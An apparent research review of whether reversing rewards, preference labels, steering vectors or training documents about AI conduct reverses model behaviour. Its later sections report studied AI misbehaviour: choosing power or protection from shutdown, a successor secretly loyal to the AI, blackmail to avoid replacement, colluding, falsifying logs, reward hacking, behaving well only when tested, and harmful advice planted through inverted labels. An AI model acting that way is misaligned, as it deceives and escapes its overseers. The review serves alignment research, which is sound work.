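A vector that improved a model's judgement of harm shouldn't make it refuse harmless requests more often. In the Qwen models, adding the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while adding the one for self-awareness reduced them. Both results fit a general shift in how readily the models refuse.

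Overlap with the refusal direction probably doesn't explain the whole effect on safety, though. Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction and repeated the experiment. If that part were responsible for the entire effect, the effect should have disappeared, but it shrank by only 11% to 25% on average, depending on the model. They suggest that the trimmed vectors may still overlap with other refusal directions, or that later layers may rebuild the missing part. Overlap with the refusal direction may also correlate with some other difference between the traits that causes much of the effect.

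Li and colleagues call the effect geometric rather than semantic. But the refusal direction also has a meaning, so it may be more accurate to say that these vectors have a second meaning their labels omit, and that subtracting a vector reverses both meanings.

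## Does training follow the sign of the reward?

A steering vector affects a model only while the model is generating text, whereas reinforcement learning changes its weights over hundreds or thousands of steps. The content view predicts that reversing the reward will teach the opposite behaviour, while the elicitation view predicts that the reward's sign will matter much less.

OpenAI ran this flip by accident in 2019, while training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe the method. Labellers saw four continuations of a passage and picked the best, and about 5,000 such choices were enough to train a reward model, which gives each continuation a score *r*. The language model then trained on

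*R* = *r* − *b*·log(*p*/*p*_ref)

where *p* is the probability that the model now gives the continuation, *p*_ref is the probability that the original model gave it, and *b* sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The labellers judged only style, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, because negating all of *R* also rewards the model for text that the original model finds unlikely. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. This most naturally means that the two flips cancelled for the penalty, leaving −*r* − *b*·log(*p*/*p*_ref). The model still lost reward for drifting from the original model, but it now gained reward for continuations that labellers would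 dislike.

The text stayed fluent, but its tone turned negative. OpenAI had also told the labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote only that kind of text. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when the run had finished.

With the correct sign, labellers preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time on this task. Training therefore followed the reward under both signs, but explicit text isn't the opposite of cheerful text. The reward model had learned everything the labellers cared about, including a rule against explicit text. That rule hardly matters in normal training, because a model rewarded for cheerful writing gains little by breaking it. Once the sign changed, breaking it earned the highest reward.

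### What the theory predicts

Most of the later experiments use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one question, each answer *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ, and training uses the answer's *advantage*:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and an experimenter replaces *r* with 1 − *r*. The mean becomes one minus the old mean and the standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage changes sign but keeps its magnitude. If 6 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. After the flip, these become −1.29 and +0.77.

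Two runs that start from the same model and the same sampled answers, but with rewards of opposite sign, will make exactly opposite first updates. The drift penalty doesn't affect this first update because it is at its minimum at the starting model, where its slope is zero. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and neither run learns anything from that question.

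After the first update the two models write different answers, so they no longer train on the same data. Clipping, which keeps updates small, adds another asymmetry. GRPO ignores further increases in a token's probability once it has risen by a set proportion, often 20%, and further decreases once it has fallen by the same proportion. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so clipping limits only how far its probability falls. Clipping can therefore favour what a model already tends to write, whatever the reward.

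As the first section explained, ideal training with a drift penalty ends with answer probabilities proportional to *p*_ref·exp(*r*/*b*). The flip leads to *p*_ref·exp(−*r*/*b*). (Using 1 − *r* gives the same result as −*r*, because the extra constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.) The formula has a further consequence for answers that earn the same reward, shown here with invented numbers and *b* = 0.25:

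| Answer | Original model | Trained on *r* | Trained on 1 − *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| A common mistake | 40% | 1.4% | 78.6% |
| Nonsense | 10% | 0.4% | 19.6% |

The common mistake is four times as likely as nonsense in every column. The reward determines whether the model answers correctly, but the kind of wrong answer it gives depends on the original model. Gibberish may also have scored badly in 2019, but the original GPT-2 rarely wrote it, so the penalty kept it rare. Some of the experiments below set *b* to zero, which removes the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point.

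Rewards can also be wrong only some of the time. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty reward checkers and summarise a checker's errors in one number:

*J* = 1 − (share of wrong answers it rewards) − (share of correct answers it rejects)

A perfect checker has a *J* of 1, a coin toss has 0, and a fully inverted checker has −1. If the errors are random, the average training signal is *J* times what it would be with a perfect checker. In theory, a model should therefore learn when *J* is positive, drift when it is zero and collapse when it is negative.

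Flipping a share *q* of the rewards gives *J* = 1 − 2*q*. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, so *J* was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of mathematics problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. The model failed to learn when half of the rewards were flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, where *J* is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

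### Better scores from wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported results that seem to contradict this theory. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, 13.8 points with rewards for merely putting the answer in the required format, and 24.1 points with rewards for matching an incorrect answer. The version of the paper presented at a 2026 conference gives the gain from correct rewards as 29.1 points.

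Random rewards are a good matched control because they keep the training procedure but remove the information about correctness. By this comparison, only 7.7 of the 29.1 points depended on rewarding the right answers. Treating the incorrect labels as the flipped version gives an even smaller sign-dependent part of 2.5 points and a sign-independent part of 26.6 points.

But rewarding one wrong answer is different from inverting the reward. Each incorrect label was the model's most common wrong answer to the problem. Suppose the right answer is 7, and of 16 sampled answers, six are 7, five are 8 and five are various other numbers. The table gives the advantage of each answer under three rewards.

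| Answer | Correct reward | Inverted reward | Reward for answering 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (right) | +1.29 | −1.29 | −0.67 |
| 8 | −0.77 | +0.77 | +1.48 |
| Other numbers | −0.77 | +0.77 | −0.67 |

The inverted reward pushes specifically against the right answer. The reward for answering 8 pushes against the right answer about half as hard, and no harder than against wrong answers other than 8. This second reward also favours solutions that may be correct until a mistake near the end. Some of the supposedly wrong labels may be correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that built labels from model answers marked as wrong and found that 16.4% of them were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form.

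Before testing a truly inverted reward, Wu and colleagues checked their suspicion that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 problems. They showed models only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set released after Qwen2.5, Qwen reproduced none of the endings and answered 2% of the problems correctly.

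They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with five or ten steps of calculation. Many answers were long decimals that the model almost never matched exactly, so the reward ranged from 0 to 1 depending on how close the model's answer was. With correct rewards, performance rose steadily and passed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable and didn't reliably improve performance. With inverted rewards, performance collapsed quickly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern, although correct rewards didn't raise it above the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version.

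Training did follow the sign once the reward was properly inverted and the problems were new. The collapse in the inverted run shows that the reward can destroy a skill. But the inverted reward is unlikely to produce a model that is skilled at being wrong, because each problem has only one right answer and a model can earn the full reward by writing almost any number.

The comparison with MATH-500 is also imperfect, because the arithmetic problems differ from competition problems in kind as well as in novelty, and they came with a graded reward. Random and incorrect rewards did produce small gains on the five-step problems, but these faded on the ten-step ones. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to the model learning the answer format.

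### Where the gains came from

Part of the gain on MATH-500 may come from an unfair baseline. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models score much lower when the question is wrapped in the official chat format, which these models had never been trained to use. Much of the apparent improvement from reinforcement learning only returned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the score it already got without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about several papers, including Shao and colleagues', and argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a good prompt. In a sign-flip test, a baseline that is too low adds the same amount to both effects, which inflates the sign-independent part.

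*Spurious Rewards* attributes the remaining gains to clipping. Qwen2.5-Math often works through problems by writing computer code, which it cannot run, and its answers tend to be better when it does this. If clipping favours whatever a model already tends to write, random rewards could strengthen the habit. Wu and colleagues agree that clipping plays a role but think it strengthens memorised answers instead.

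Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Random rewards often still improved the model without clipping, and performance sometimes fell when they switched it on.

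Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen-Math family. A version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before training became unstable and the score dropped sharply. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. They conclude that only strong models benefit, and argue that a random reward misdirects less of the signal when most of a model's answers are already correct. This explains why random rewards harm strong models less, but it explains less well why those models improve, because in the same calculation correct answers receive no net push on average. Memorisation also remains a possible explanation, since the Llama version's base model and teacher both showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

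*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for memorisation. It measured *perplexity*, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text of problem and answer. In Llama, both rose. Qwen's result is what one would expect if it were learning to go straight to a stored answer.

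Yan and colleagues also found small gains on LiveMathBench, where they saw no sign of memorisation. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that training made the model set out its solutions in a more standard way. This is among the clearest cases of elicitation in the literature.

Even with a random reward, the effect of training depends on the prompts as well as the model, because the prompts also carry information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave OLMo-2, an open model, strings of random tokens instead of problems and rewarded its answers by coin toss. After 500 steps, the model's accuracy in maths depended sharply on whether the random tokens had come with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Two versions of the model also changed by different amounts when trained on identical answers and random rewards.

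Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains unsettled because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. The gains largely vanished on newer competition problems, and most of the dispute concerns one family of models. Qwen's scores on MATH-500 don't establish that the sign of a reward rarely matters. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study outside mathematics in which negating a judge's written criteria lowered scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while omitting criteria lowered them gradually.

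### Graders that reward bad advice

In alignment, the closest thing to a planned reward flip is an experiment from OpenAI. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained the reasoning model o3-mini with two graders, one rewarding accurate answers and the other inaccurate ones. The questions came from four narrow areas: computer code, health, law and car maintenance. They ran the experiment on the ordinary model and on a "helpful-only" version that had no safety training. (A later section covers reinforcement learning that opposes a whole constitution.)

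The team then asked the models 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models rewarded for inaccurate answers became increasingly misaligned as training went on, especially the helpful-only versions. This spread from narrow bad training to broadly bad behaviour is called *emergent misalignment*. The longest-trained models also wrote more incoherent text, so the team reported results for the latest version of each model that gave incoherent answers less than 5% of the time.

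The sign mattered, since the two graders used the same questions and procedure. Yet the inaccurate grader rewarded only bad advice in its own area, not malice. Wang and colleagues stress that a reward carries little information. When a model trains on written examples of bad advice, the examples might convey a bad character along with the errors, but here the model wrote the answers itself and received only a score. They infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. In their written reasoning, the misaligned models sometimes adopted other identities, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona".

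This result supports both the content view and the elicitation view. The sign of the reward determined which way the model's behavior changed, and most of the resulting behavior came from its earlier training. Something similar happened with GPT-2 in 2019, when reversing a preference for cheerful text led the model to produce pornography. The experiment is less informative about the other sign because the original model rarely gave malicious answers, which left little room for a reduction (a floor effect).

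### Swapped preference labels

Many rewards come from a reward model, so an attacker or a careless developer could reverse the sign one stage earlier, in the preference pairs. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested this on two open reward models. Each training pair contained sound advice and plausible but harmful advice on the same question, matched for length and hedging, and labelled the harmful answer as better. They trained on 1,000 pairs, all medical or all financial, then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight areas of life.

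They also trained a control on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. These are the results for the reward model built on Llama:

| Training | Harmful answer scored higher | Average score gap (harmful minus sound) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −37.1 |
| Politeness control | 9.5% | −3.0 |
| Medical pairs, inverted | 87.6% | +2.6 |
| Financial pairs, inverted | 97.6% | +3.6 |

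The content of the training pairs seems to explain nearly all of the change in how often the model scored the sound answer above the harmful one, but little of the change in the gap between their scores. The politeness control moved the gap by 34.1 points, and inverted medical pairs moved it by only 5.6 points more. Puri and Prakash traced the shared part to a compression inside the model. Narrow training of either kind made the model's activations for sound and harmful answers much more alike, which shrank the range of its scores without changing which answer scored higher. Only the harmful labels then reversed the order, later in training. After 10 of 63 steps, the compression was already well advanced, but the model still scored the sound answer higher in more than 90% of pairs.

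The raw gap exaggerates the shared part of the shift because the scale shrinks. Dividing each average gap by its own standard deviation gives about −2.8 before training, −1.3 for the control and +1.2 for the inverted medical pairs. By this measure, the control accounts for a little over a third of the shift. Some of that third may also come from content, since the politer answers were less specific and the harmful answers in the test tended to be reassuring.

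The reversal spread well beyond the training topics, but it wasn't complete. Across the seven areas absent from its training, the medically trained model scored the harmful answer higher in 86% of pairs. On broad questions like those Wang and colleagues asked, that share was 17% after medical training and 37% after financial training. On a standard safety test for reward models, the two inverted models lost only 11.0 and 6.6 points of accuracy, far short of a reversal. They seem to have learned to favour plausible bad advice rather than harm in general. Puri and Prakash did not do a training run with the labels the right way round, but such a run could not have lowered a share that was already zero.

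Inverted pairs had a weaker effect on the language models that the reward models were built from. Puri and Prakash trained these language models with DPO and measured how often they gave the harmful answer a higher probability per token. The share rose from 24.8% to about 70% in Llama and from 22.5% to about 30% in Qwen. None of the 800 answers that the DPO-trained Llama wrote to broad questions was misaligned. The same 1,000 labels can therefore reverse a model's judgements of other people's text while leaving its own writing almost unchanged. It is still unknown whether a language model trained against one of the inverted reward models would become harmful.

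### Correct labels with the wrong result

A sign-flip test assumes that the original sign works as intended. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, give an example where it didn't. They used DPO on 251,334 human judgements of everyday actions to train four models to express the correct judgement. The models learned to do so, but they also became easier to attack. In Qwen3-8B, the success rate of one set of attacks designed to extract harmful answers rose by 11.4 percentage points.

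In the same study, Li and colleagues also used the judgements to train the model's activations instead of its answers, so that actions people judge alike produce similar activations. This lowered the attack success rate in Qwen3-8B from 26.2% to 14.7%. As a control, they shuffled the judgements among the actions, which destroys the content without reversing it, as in Raj's shuffled steering vectors. The table gives the fall in the attack success rate, in percentage points.

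| Model | Correct judgements | Shuffled judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.45 | 2.34 |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.15 | 4.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.33 | 1.67 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.00 | 1.33 |

Between a fifth and two thirds of the benefit remained when the judgements were shuffled onto the wrong actions. The control still had some content, so this doesn't mean that training of any kind makes models safer. Li and colleagues picked the version of each shuffled model that best matched the real judgements, which favours runs where some structure survived by chance. When they instead followed one shuffled run of Qwen3-8B from start to finish, they found no detectable change in attack success. A test with fully reversed judgements would have been useful, since shuffling can't show whether the wrong moral structure does harm.

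In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) explain one way correct labels can backfire. DPO widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, but both can become less likely, which shifts probability to other answers. They trained small models on a single question with one-word answers, labelling "No" as better than "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. They call this *likelihood displacement*.

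The cause lies in how a model scores words. It represents each word as a vector, and a word's score is the product of that vector with the model's final activations. Training on a pair pushes the activations along the difference between the preferred and the rejected word. Suppose, to invent a simple case, that the first number in each vector stands for disagreement and the second for emphasis:

- "No" is (1, 0).
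- "Never" is (1.2, 1).
- "Yes" is (−1, 0).

The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.2, −1). A step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −1.24, of "No" by −0.2 and of "Yes" by +0.2. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened as the label required, but the winner is "Yes". Both words in the pair express disagreement, so most of it cancels in the difference, and what remains points slightly towards agreement. (Real training also adjusts the word vectors themselves, which helps "No".)

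Training a model to prefer refusals can make it refuse less. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe request, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. Training on these labels cut the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. In Gemma-2B-IT, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the pair taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, and probability shifted from refusals to harmful answers.

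To remedy this, Razin and colleagues filtered the training pairs. They scored how similarly the model internally represented the two answers in each pair, then trained on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers. This raised refusal rates. Simple measures of similarity, such as the number of differing characters, did not identify the pairs that caused the problem.

Razin and colleagues did not swap the labels, but one detail of their study indicates what a swap would do. When both answers were refusals, a separate model chose the better one, and the researchers got similar results when they chose at random. Swapping random labels leaves them random, so for those pairs the flipped training set would on average be the same as the original and should lower refusals just as much. A researcher who found that both versions lowered refusals might conclude that the model ignores preference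 labels, even though most of the pairs contained no preference about refusing.

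## Training on documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

Rewards and preference labels rate a model's output, whereas documents about AI describe conduct. Training on these documents might teach the model that conduct, or it might only make the subject of AI conduct salient, as in the elicitation view. Two teams have run the sign-flip test with documents from the same collection, and their results suggest different answers.

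### Four models trained from scratch

Tice and colleagues investigated self-fulfilling misalignment, the worry that AIs may misbehave because they were trained on text that says AIs misbehave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, which let them control all the training data. They trained the baseline model on ordinary web text, and the filtered model on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more models on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents described in the first section. One model got the documents in which AIs take the aligned action, and the other got those in which AIs take the misaligned action. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training data and look like texts such as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film summaries.

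In the test questions, the misaligned option always offers the AI something useful, such as more power or protection from shutdown. In one example, an AI is designing its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the AI's own values while hiding this from evaluators. Besides the questions that the documents were written for, the team used 1,503 others, based on a textbook, that had no matching documents. These are the shares of misaligned answers before any training as an assistant:

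| Model | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Aligned documents | 9% | 6% |
| Misaligned documents | 51% | 40% |

Aligned documents had a large effect that carried over to the textbook questions, while the effect of misaligned documents was small and did not carry over. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing discussion of AI.

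The textbook questions are a fairly easy test of generalisation, though, because the same language model wrote both sets of questions and the tempting option is the wrong one in both. One reader of an early draft guessed that much of the effect came from how closely the documents resembled the questions. He pointed out that two collections of fiction the team had tried, one of them classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI, did far worse than the main documents. Tice and colleagues replied that the stories were much less dense, with perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the AI should behave. Either explanation could be right. Distinguishing them would require documents that are just as dense but about situations unlike those in the test.

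### How lopsided is the effect?

We can apply the scoring here by counting aligned answers instead of misaligned ones. On the questions with matching documents, aligned documents raised the share of aligned answers by 35.5 percentage points and misaligned documents lowered it by 6.1. The sign-dependent part is therefore 20.8 points and the sign-independent part is 14.7. On the textbook questions, the two parts are about equal, at 17.1 and 16.6. Taken at face value, these results mean that 40% to 50% of the benefit of the aligned documents doesn't depend on what the AIs in them do.

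The percentage scale doesn't cause this asymmetry, because a baseline of 45% leaves plenty of room for change in both directions. In log-odds, the effects are +2.08 and −0.24, which is even more lopsided than in percentage points.

The choice of baseline is a more likely explanation for the uneven effects. The baseline model had already been trained on web text about AI, including some about AIs that go badly wrong, so the misaligned documents partly repeated what it had seen. The filtered model is arguably a more neutral starting point. Its rate is 31%, and adding the web's discussion of AI raises that by 14 points and the misaligned documents by another 6, for a total of 20. Adding aligned documents to the filtered text instead lowers the rate by 27 points, to 4%. These effects look much more even in percentage points, though in log-odds the aligned documents still have nearly three times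 the effect. The comparison is only suggestive, because the decrease comes from synthetic documents alone, while the increase comes from a mixture of web text and synthetic documents.

The baseline score may also partly reflect a bias towards one answer position. The team asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The baseline model had the strongest position bias. If that bias pulled its score towards 50%, the model preferred aligned answers more strongly than its 45% score would indicate, and the true effects were less lopsided than they appear.

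The team could afford to train each model only once, at about $35,000 per run. The paper's margins of error therefore cover variation between ways of asking the question, not variation between training runs. Chance variation between runs might explain a gap of 6 points, but it is very unlikely to explain a gap of 36.

### Timing, and what survives later training

Tice and colleagues also trained versions with the synthetic documents included only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. They then gave every version the same assistant training, which consisted of 2.15 million example conversations followed by DPO on about 270,000 preference pairs. Some of this was safety training, but it mostly concerned dangerous or toxic requests, not deception or power-seeking.

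The table gives the share of misaligned answers on the questions with matching documents. In the last three rows, a system prompt tells the model that it is helpful, honest and harmless. The two parts are in percentage points of aligned answers.

| Documents read | Aligned documents | Baseline | Misaligned documents | Sign-dependent part | Sign-independent part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before assistant training* | | | | | |
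| Throughout | 9% | 45% | 51% | 21 | 15 |
| In midtraining | 6% | 45% | 67% | 31 | 8 |
| After midtraining | 1% | 45% | 74% | 36 | 8 |
| *After assistant training* | | | | | |
| Throughout | 9% | 34% | 21% | 6 | 18 |
| In midtraining | 14% | 34% | 42% | 14 | 5 |
| After midtraining | 9% | 34% | 43% | 17 | 8 |

Before assistant training, documents that came late in training produced a clear reversal, with the model picking the misaligned option 74% of the time. Guessing wouldn't explain that rate, and greater alertness to the subject wouldn't give the model a reason to prefer the misaligned option. So models can pick up the conduct that documents describe, whether good or bad, at least on questions close to the documents. Much of this effect remained after assistant training.

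The model that read misaligned documents throughout was an exception. After assistant training it gave misaligned answers 21% of the time, against 34% for the baseline, so both sets of documents had made the model better behaved. This is a same-direction effect, with a sign-independent part three times the size of the sign-dependent one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has read a lot about bad behaviour early on may be easier to train out of it, but they acknowledge that they understand little about this result. The same model had already become less misaligned early in midtraining, while it was still reading misaligned documents at the same rate, and they found no obvious error in the set-up that would explain it.

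The effects of the documents also persisted when the team trained the finished models further on quiz questions and Python code. But aligned documents gave no protection against emergent misalignment. When the team trained the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one trained from the start on documents about well-behaved AIs.

### The same documents in a larger model

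In March 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* They started with a model that had completed ordinary pretraining and was about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, or about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misaligned ones. A third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three to reason, using examples and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and question answering.

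None of the three had any safety training, so they were in effect helpful-only models. OpenAI left safety training out because it might have strengthened or masked the effect of the documents. That makes the comparison cleaner, but it leaves open what the same documents would do in a deployed model, which would have had safety training.

The team ran three groups of tests, at increasing distance from the documents.

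On the closest test, Tice and colleagues' own multiple-choice questions, the model trained on aligned documents did best, the one trained on neither kind of document came second, and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models scored much higher than the 6.9-billion-parameter ones, so a ceiling effect may have narrowed the gaps.

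Next came seven chat tests, including compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT traffic, and willingness to remove safety checks. On all seven, both sets of documents left the model at or above the baseline. On five of them the two versions scored about the same. The exceptions went in opposite directions:

- On the Alignment Generalization Benchmark, the model trained on *misaligned* documents did better. This test poses hard trade-offs in fields such as health and law, and grades answers on things like concern for long-term outcomes and respect for people's choices.
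- On Blackmail, the model trained on *aligned* documents did better. This is a staged scenario in which the model is about to be replaced and has the means to blackmail someone.

These were also the two tests on which the documents helped most compared with the baseline. The blackmail test looks much like the dilemmas in the documents, so if their content influences anything beyond multiple-choice answers, the effect could plausibly appear there. But with seven tests and one run per version, one exception in each direction could also be noise.

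The agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task instead of answering a question, were the furthest away. In some, the model had a chance to break rules secretly, and in others it was given coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. The model trained on the aligned documents did best on two of these tests (colluding with another AI and falsifying logs) and worst on a third (checking a long document). The three models' average scores across all the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

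The aligned and misaligned documents had opposite effects on multiple-choice questions, moved chat behavior in the same direction, and had no clear effect on agentic tasks. Because the misaligned documents also improved chat behavior, it is hard to attribute the modest improvement from the aligned documents to their teaching good conduct. OpenAI would have missed this if it had compared the aligned documents only with the baseline.

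### Salience and its rivals

OpenAI suggests that the subject of the documents is what helped in chat. Both sets are full of AIs that deceive, seek power or decide against it, and training on either may make a model more likely to recognise such situations. OpenAI also guesses that if alignment failures are more salient to a model, it may learn good habits more efficiently during reinforcement learning. Scores on every chat test except Blackmail did rise during that stage, even though the training was about mathematics, code and reasoning.

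The salience explanation needs the guess about reinforcement learning, because salience alone doesn't predict whether a model will behave better or worse. A model that is more alert to a chance to deceive could take it as easily as decline it. Simpler versions of the explanation also conflict with the filtered model's results. Before assistant training, training on less text about AI made the model better behaved, the opposite of what we would expect if attention to the subject were enough to improve behavior. The content of ordinary web text about AI explains that result more easily.

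An older experiment at Anthropic suggests that content and salience can both have an effect. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents claiming either that Claude often games its tasks to earn a higher reward or that it never does. Neither set contained demonstrations, and both used the relevant keywords about equally often. In the largest model of one series, such gaming rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the first set and fell to 3.5% with the second. But reasoning about how to earn reward rose with both sets, from 0.5% to 7.3% with the first and to 2.2% with the second. The increase with the second set may still be due to content, since some of its documents argued that doing what the user wants is the best way to earn reward.

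Several other explanations compete with salience, and OpenAI raises some of them itself.

Both sets of documents could help a model recognise when it is being tested and behave well during the test, because many of them describe AIs in safety evaluations. This would produce the same chat results as salience, but some of the improvement would disappear when the model didn't suspect a test. OpenAI did not control for this.

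Perhaps 340 million tokens were too few to change the model's character. That could explain why the two sets differed so little in chat, but not why both beat the baseline. Hu and colleagues found that most of the change in their models came within about the first 59 million tokens, although their tests covered much the same conduct as their documents described.

*Fictional format.* The post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that language models are good at recognising synthetic text, and that a model may treat these documents as fabrications because nothing else it reads refers to them. If so, it might learn the topic but discount the message. A reply to the post cites a 2025 study in which the reliability of a document's source made little difference to what models learned. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on 14 million tokens of openly fictional stories lowered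 misalignment in tests that didn't resemble the stories. However, they compared the stories with no stories at all, so salience could explain that result too.

The best evidence that later training can override the documents comes from Baines and colleagues, who invented a shipping world where dispatchers follow either a charter or the profit motive. After training each model on its documents, the team trained it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives then conflicted, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. The documents had determined what each model did, which salience can't explain. But when the team changed just 164 of the examples to favour the other motive, those figures fell to 13% and 46%. In conversation, the charter model could still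 describe the charter and endorsed it.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In another model, training on documents about the charter raised the rate of following it by 34 points over a control when the later training used examples, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When models wrote out their reasoning, some quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit. OpenAI's results could have a similar cause, but the two experiments differ. OpenAI's reinforcement learning was unrelated to the conduct in the documents, while the model in the shipping experiment was trained on the same task it was later tested on.

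This explanation accounts for the lack of difference between the two sets of documents. Like the shortage of data, it doesn't account for the gain that both sets produced, so it would have to be combined with salience, awareness of testing or something else.

Another possibility is that any text of that kind would have had the same effect in chat. OpenAI's baseline skipped the document stage, so the other two models differed from it by 340 million tokens of additional training as well as by the topic.

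### A corpus that takes no side

Neither study includes the neutral control that the elicitation view requires, which here would be documents about AI that don't indicate how AIs behave. Together, this control and an equal amount of unrelated synthetic text would separate the main explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts for good behaviour, compared with a model that skips this training stage.

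| If the cause is | Unrelated text | Neutral text about AI | Aligned documents | Misaligned documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conduct described | No change | No change | Better | Worse |
| The topic | No change | Better | Better | Better |
| Extra training of any kind | Better | Better | Better | Better |

The explanation that models know they are being tested predicts the same row of results as the explanation that the documents' topic matters. Telling the two apart would require some tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use. Checking whether there was too little data requires training on several different amounts, and checking the effect of reinforcement learning requires testing the model before that stage as well as after it.

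Neutral documents are hard to write, because a story in which an AI could deceive its developers already implies that AIs might. If the story stops before the decision, the model may fill in the ending it predicts. It would be simpler to mix the existing aligned and misaligned documents in equal parts. That keeps the topic, format and vocabulary but removes most of the information about which choice AIs make, much as Raj's shuffled answer pairs did for steering vectors. The mixture would still push the model towards good conduct if aligned documents have a stronger effect than misaligned ones, as they did in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, so a small gain over the baseline would be hard to interpret. If the mixture did as well in chat as either pure set, that would be strong evidence that the AIs' choices in the documents hardly matter there.

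Documents can also describe bad behaviour without presenting it as normal. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents in which AIs behave unsafely only in a specially marked context. They then trained it on harmful advice under that marker. Its misalignment on other kinds of question without the marker was 17%, compared with 41% for a model trained with the marker but not on the documents. A set of "misaligned" documents may therefore convey both that AIs misbehave and that this is abnormal. A flip that reverses only the AI's choice doesn't control whether each document presents misbehaviour as abnormal. Many of Tice and colleagues' documents explain why the AI chose as it did. Training separately on the misaligned documents that condemn the choice and on those that don't would show whether the commentary accounts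 for some of the documents' apparent benefit.

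## Reversing, replacing and emptying a constitution

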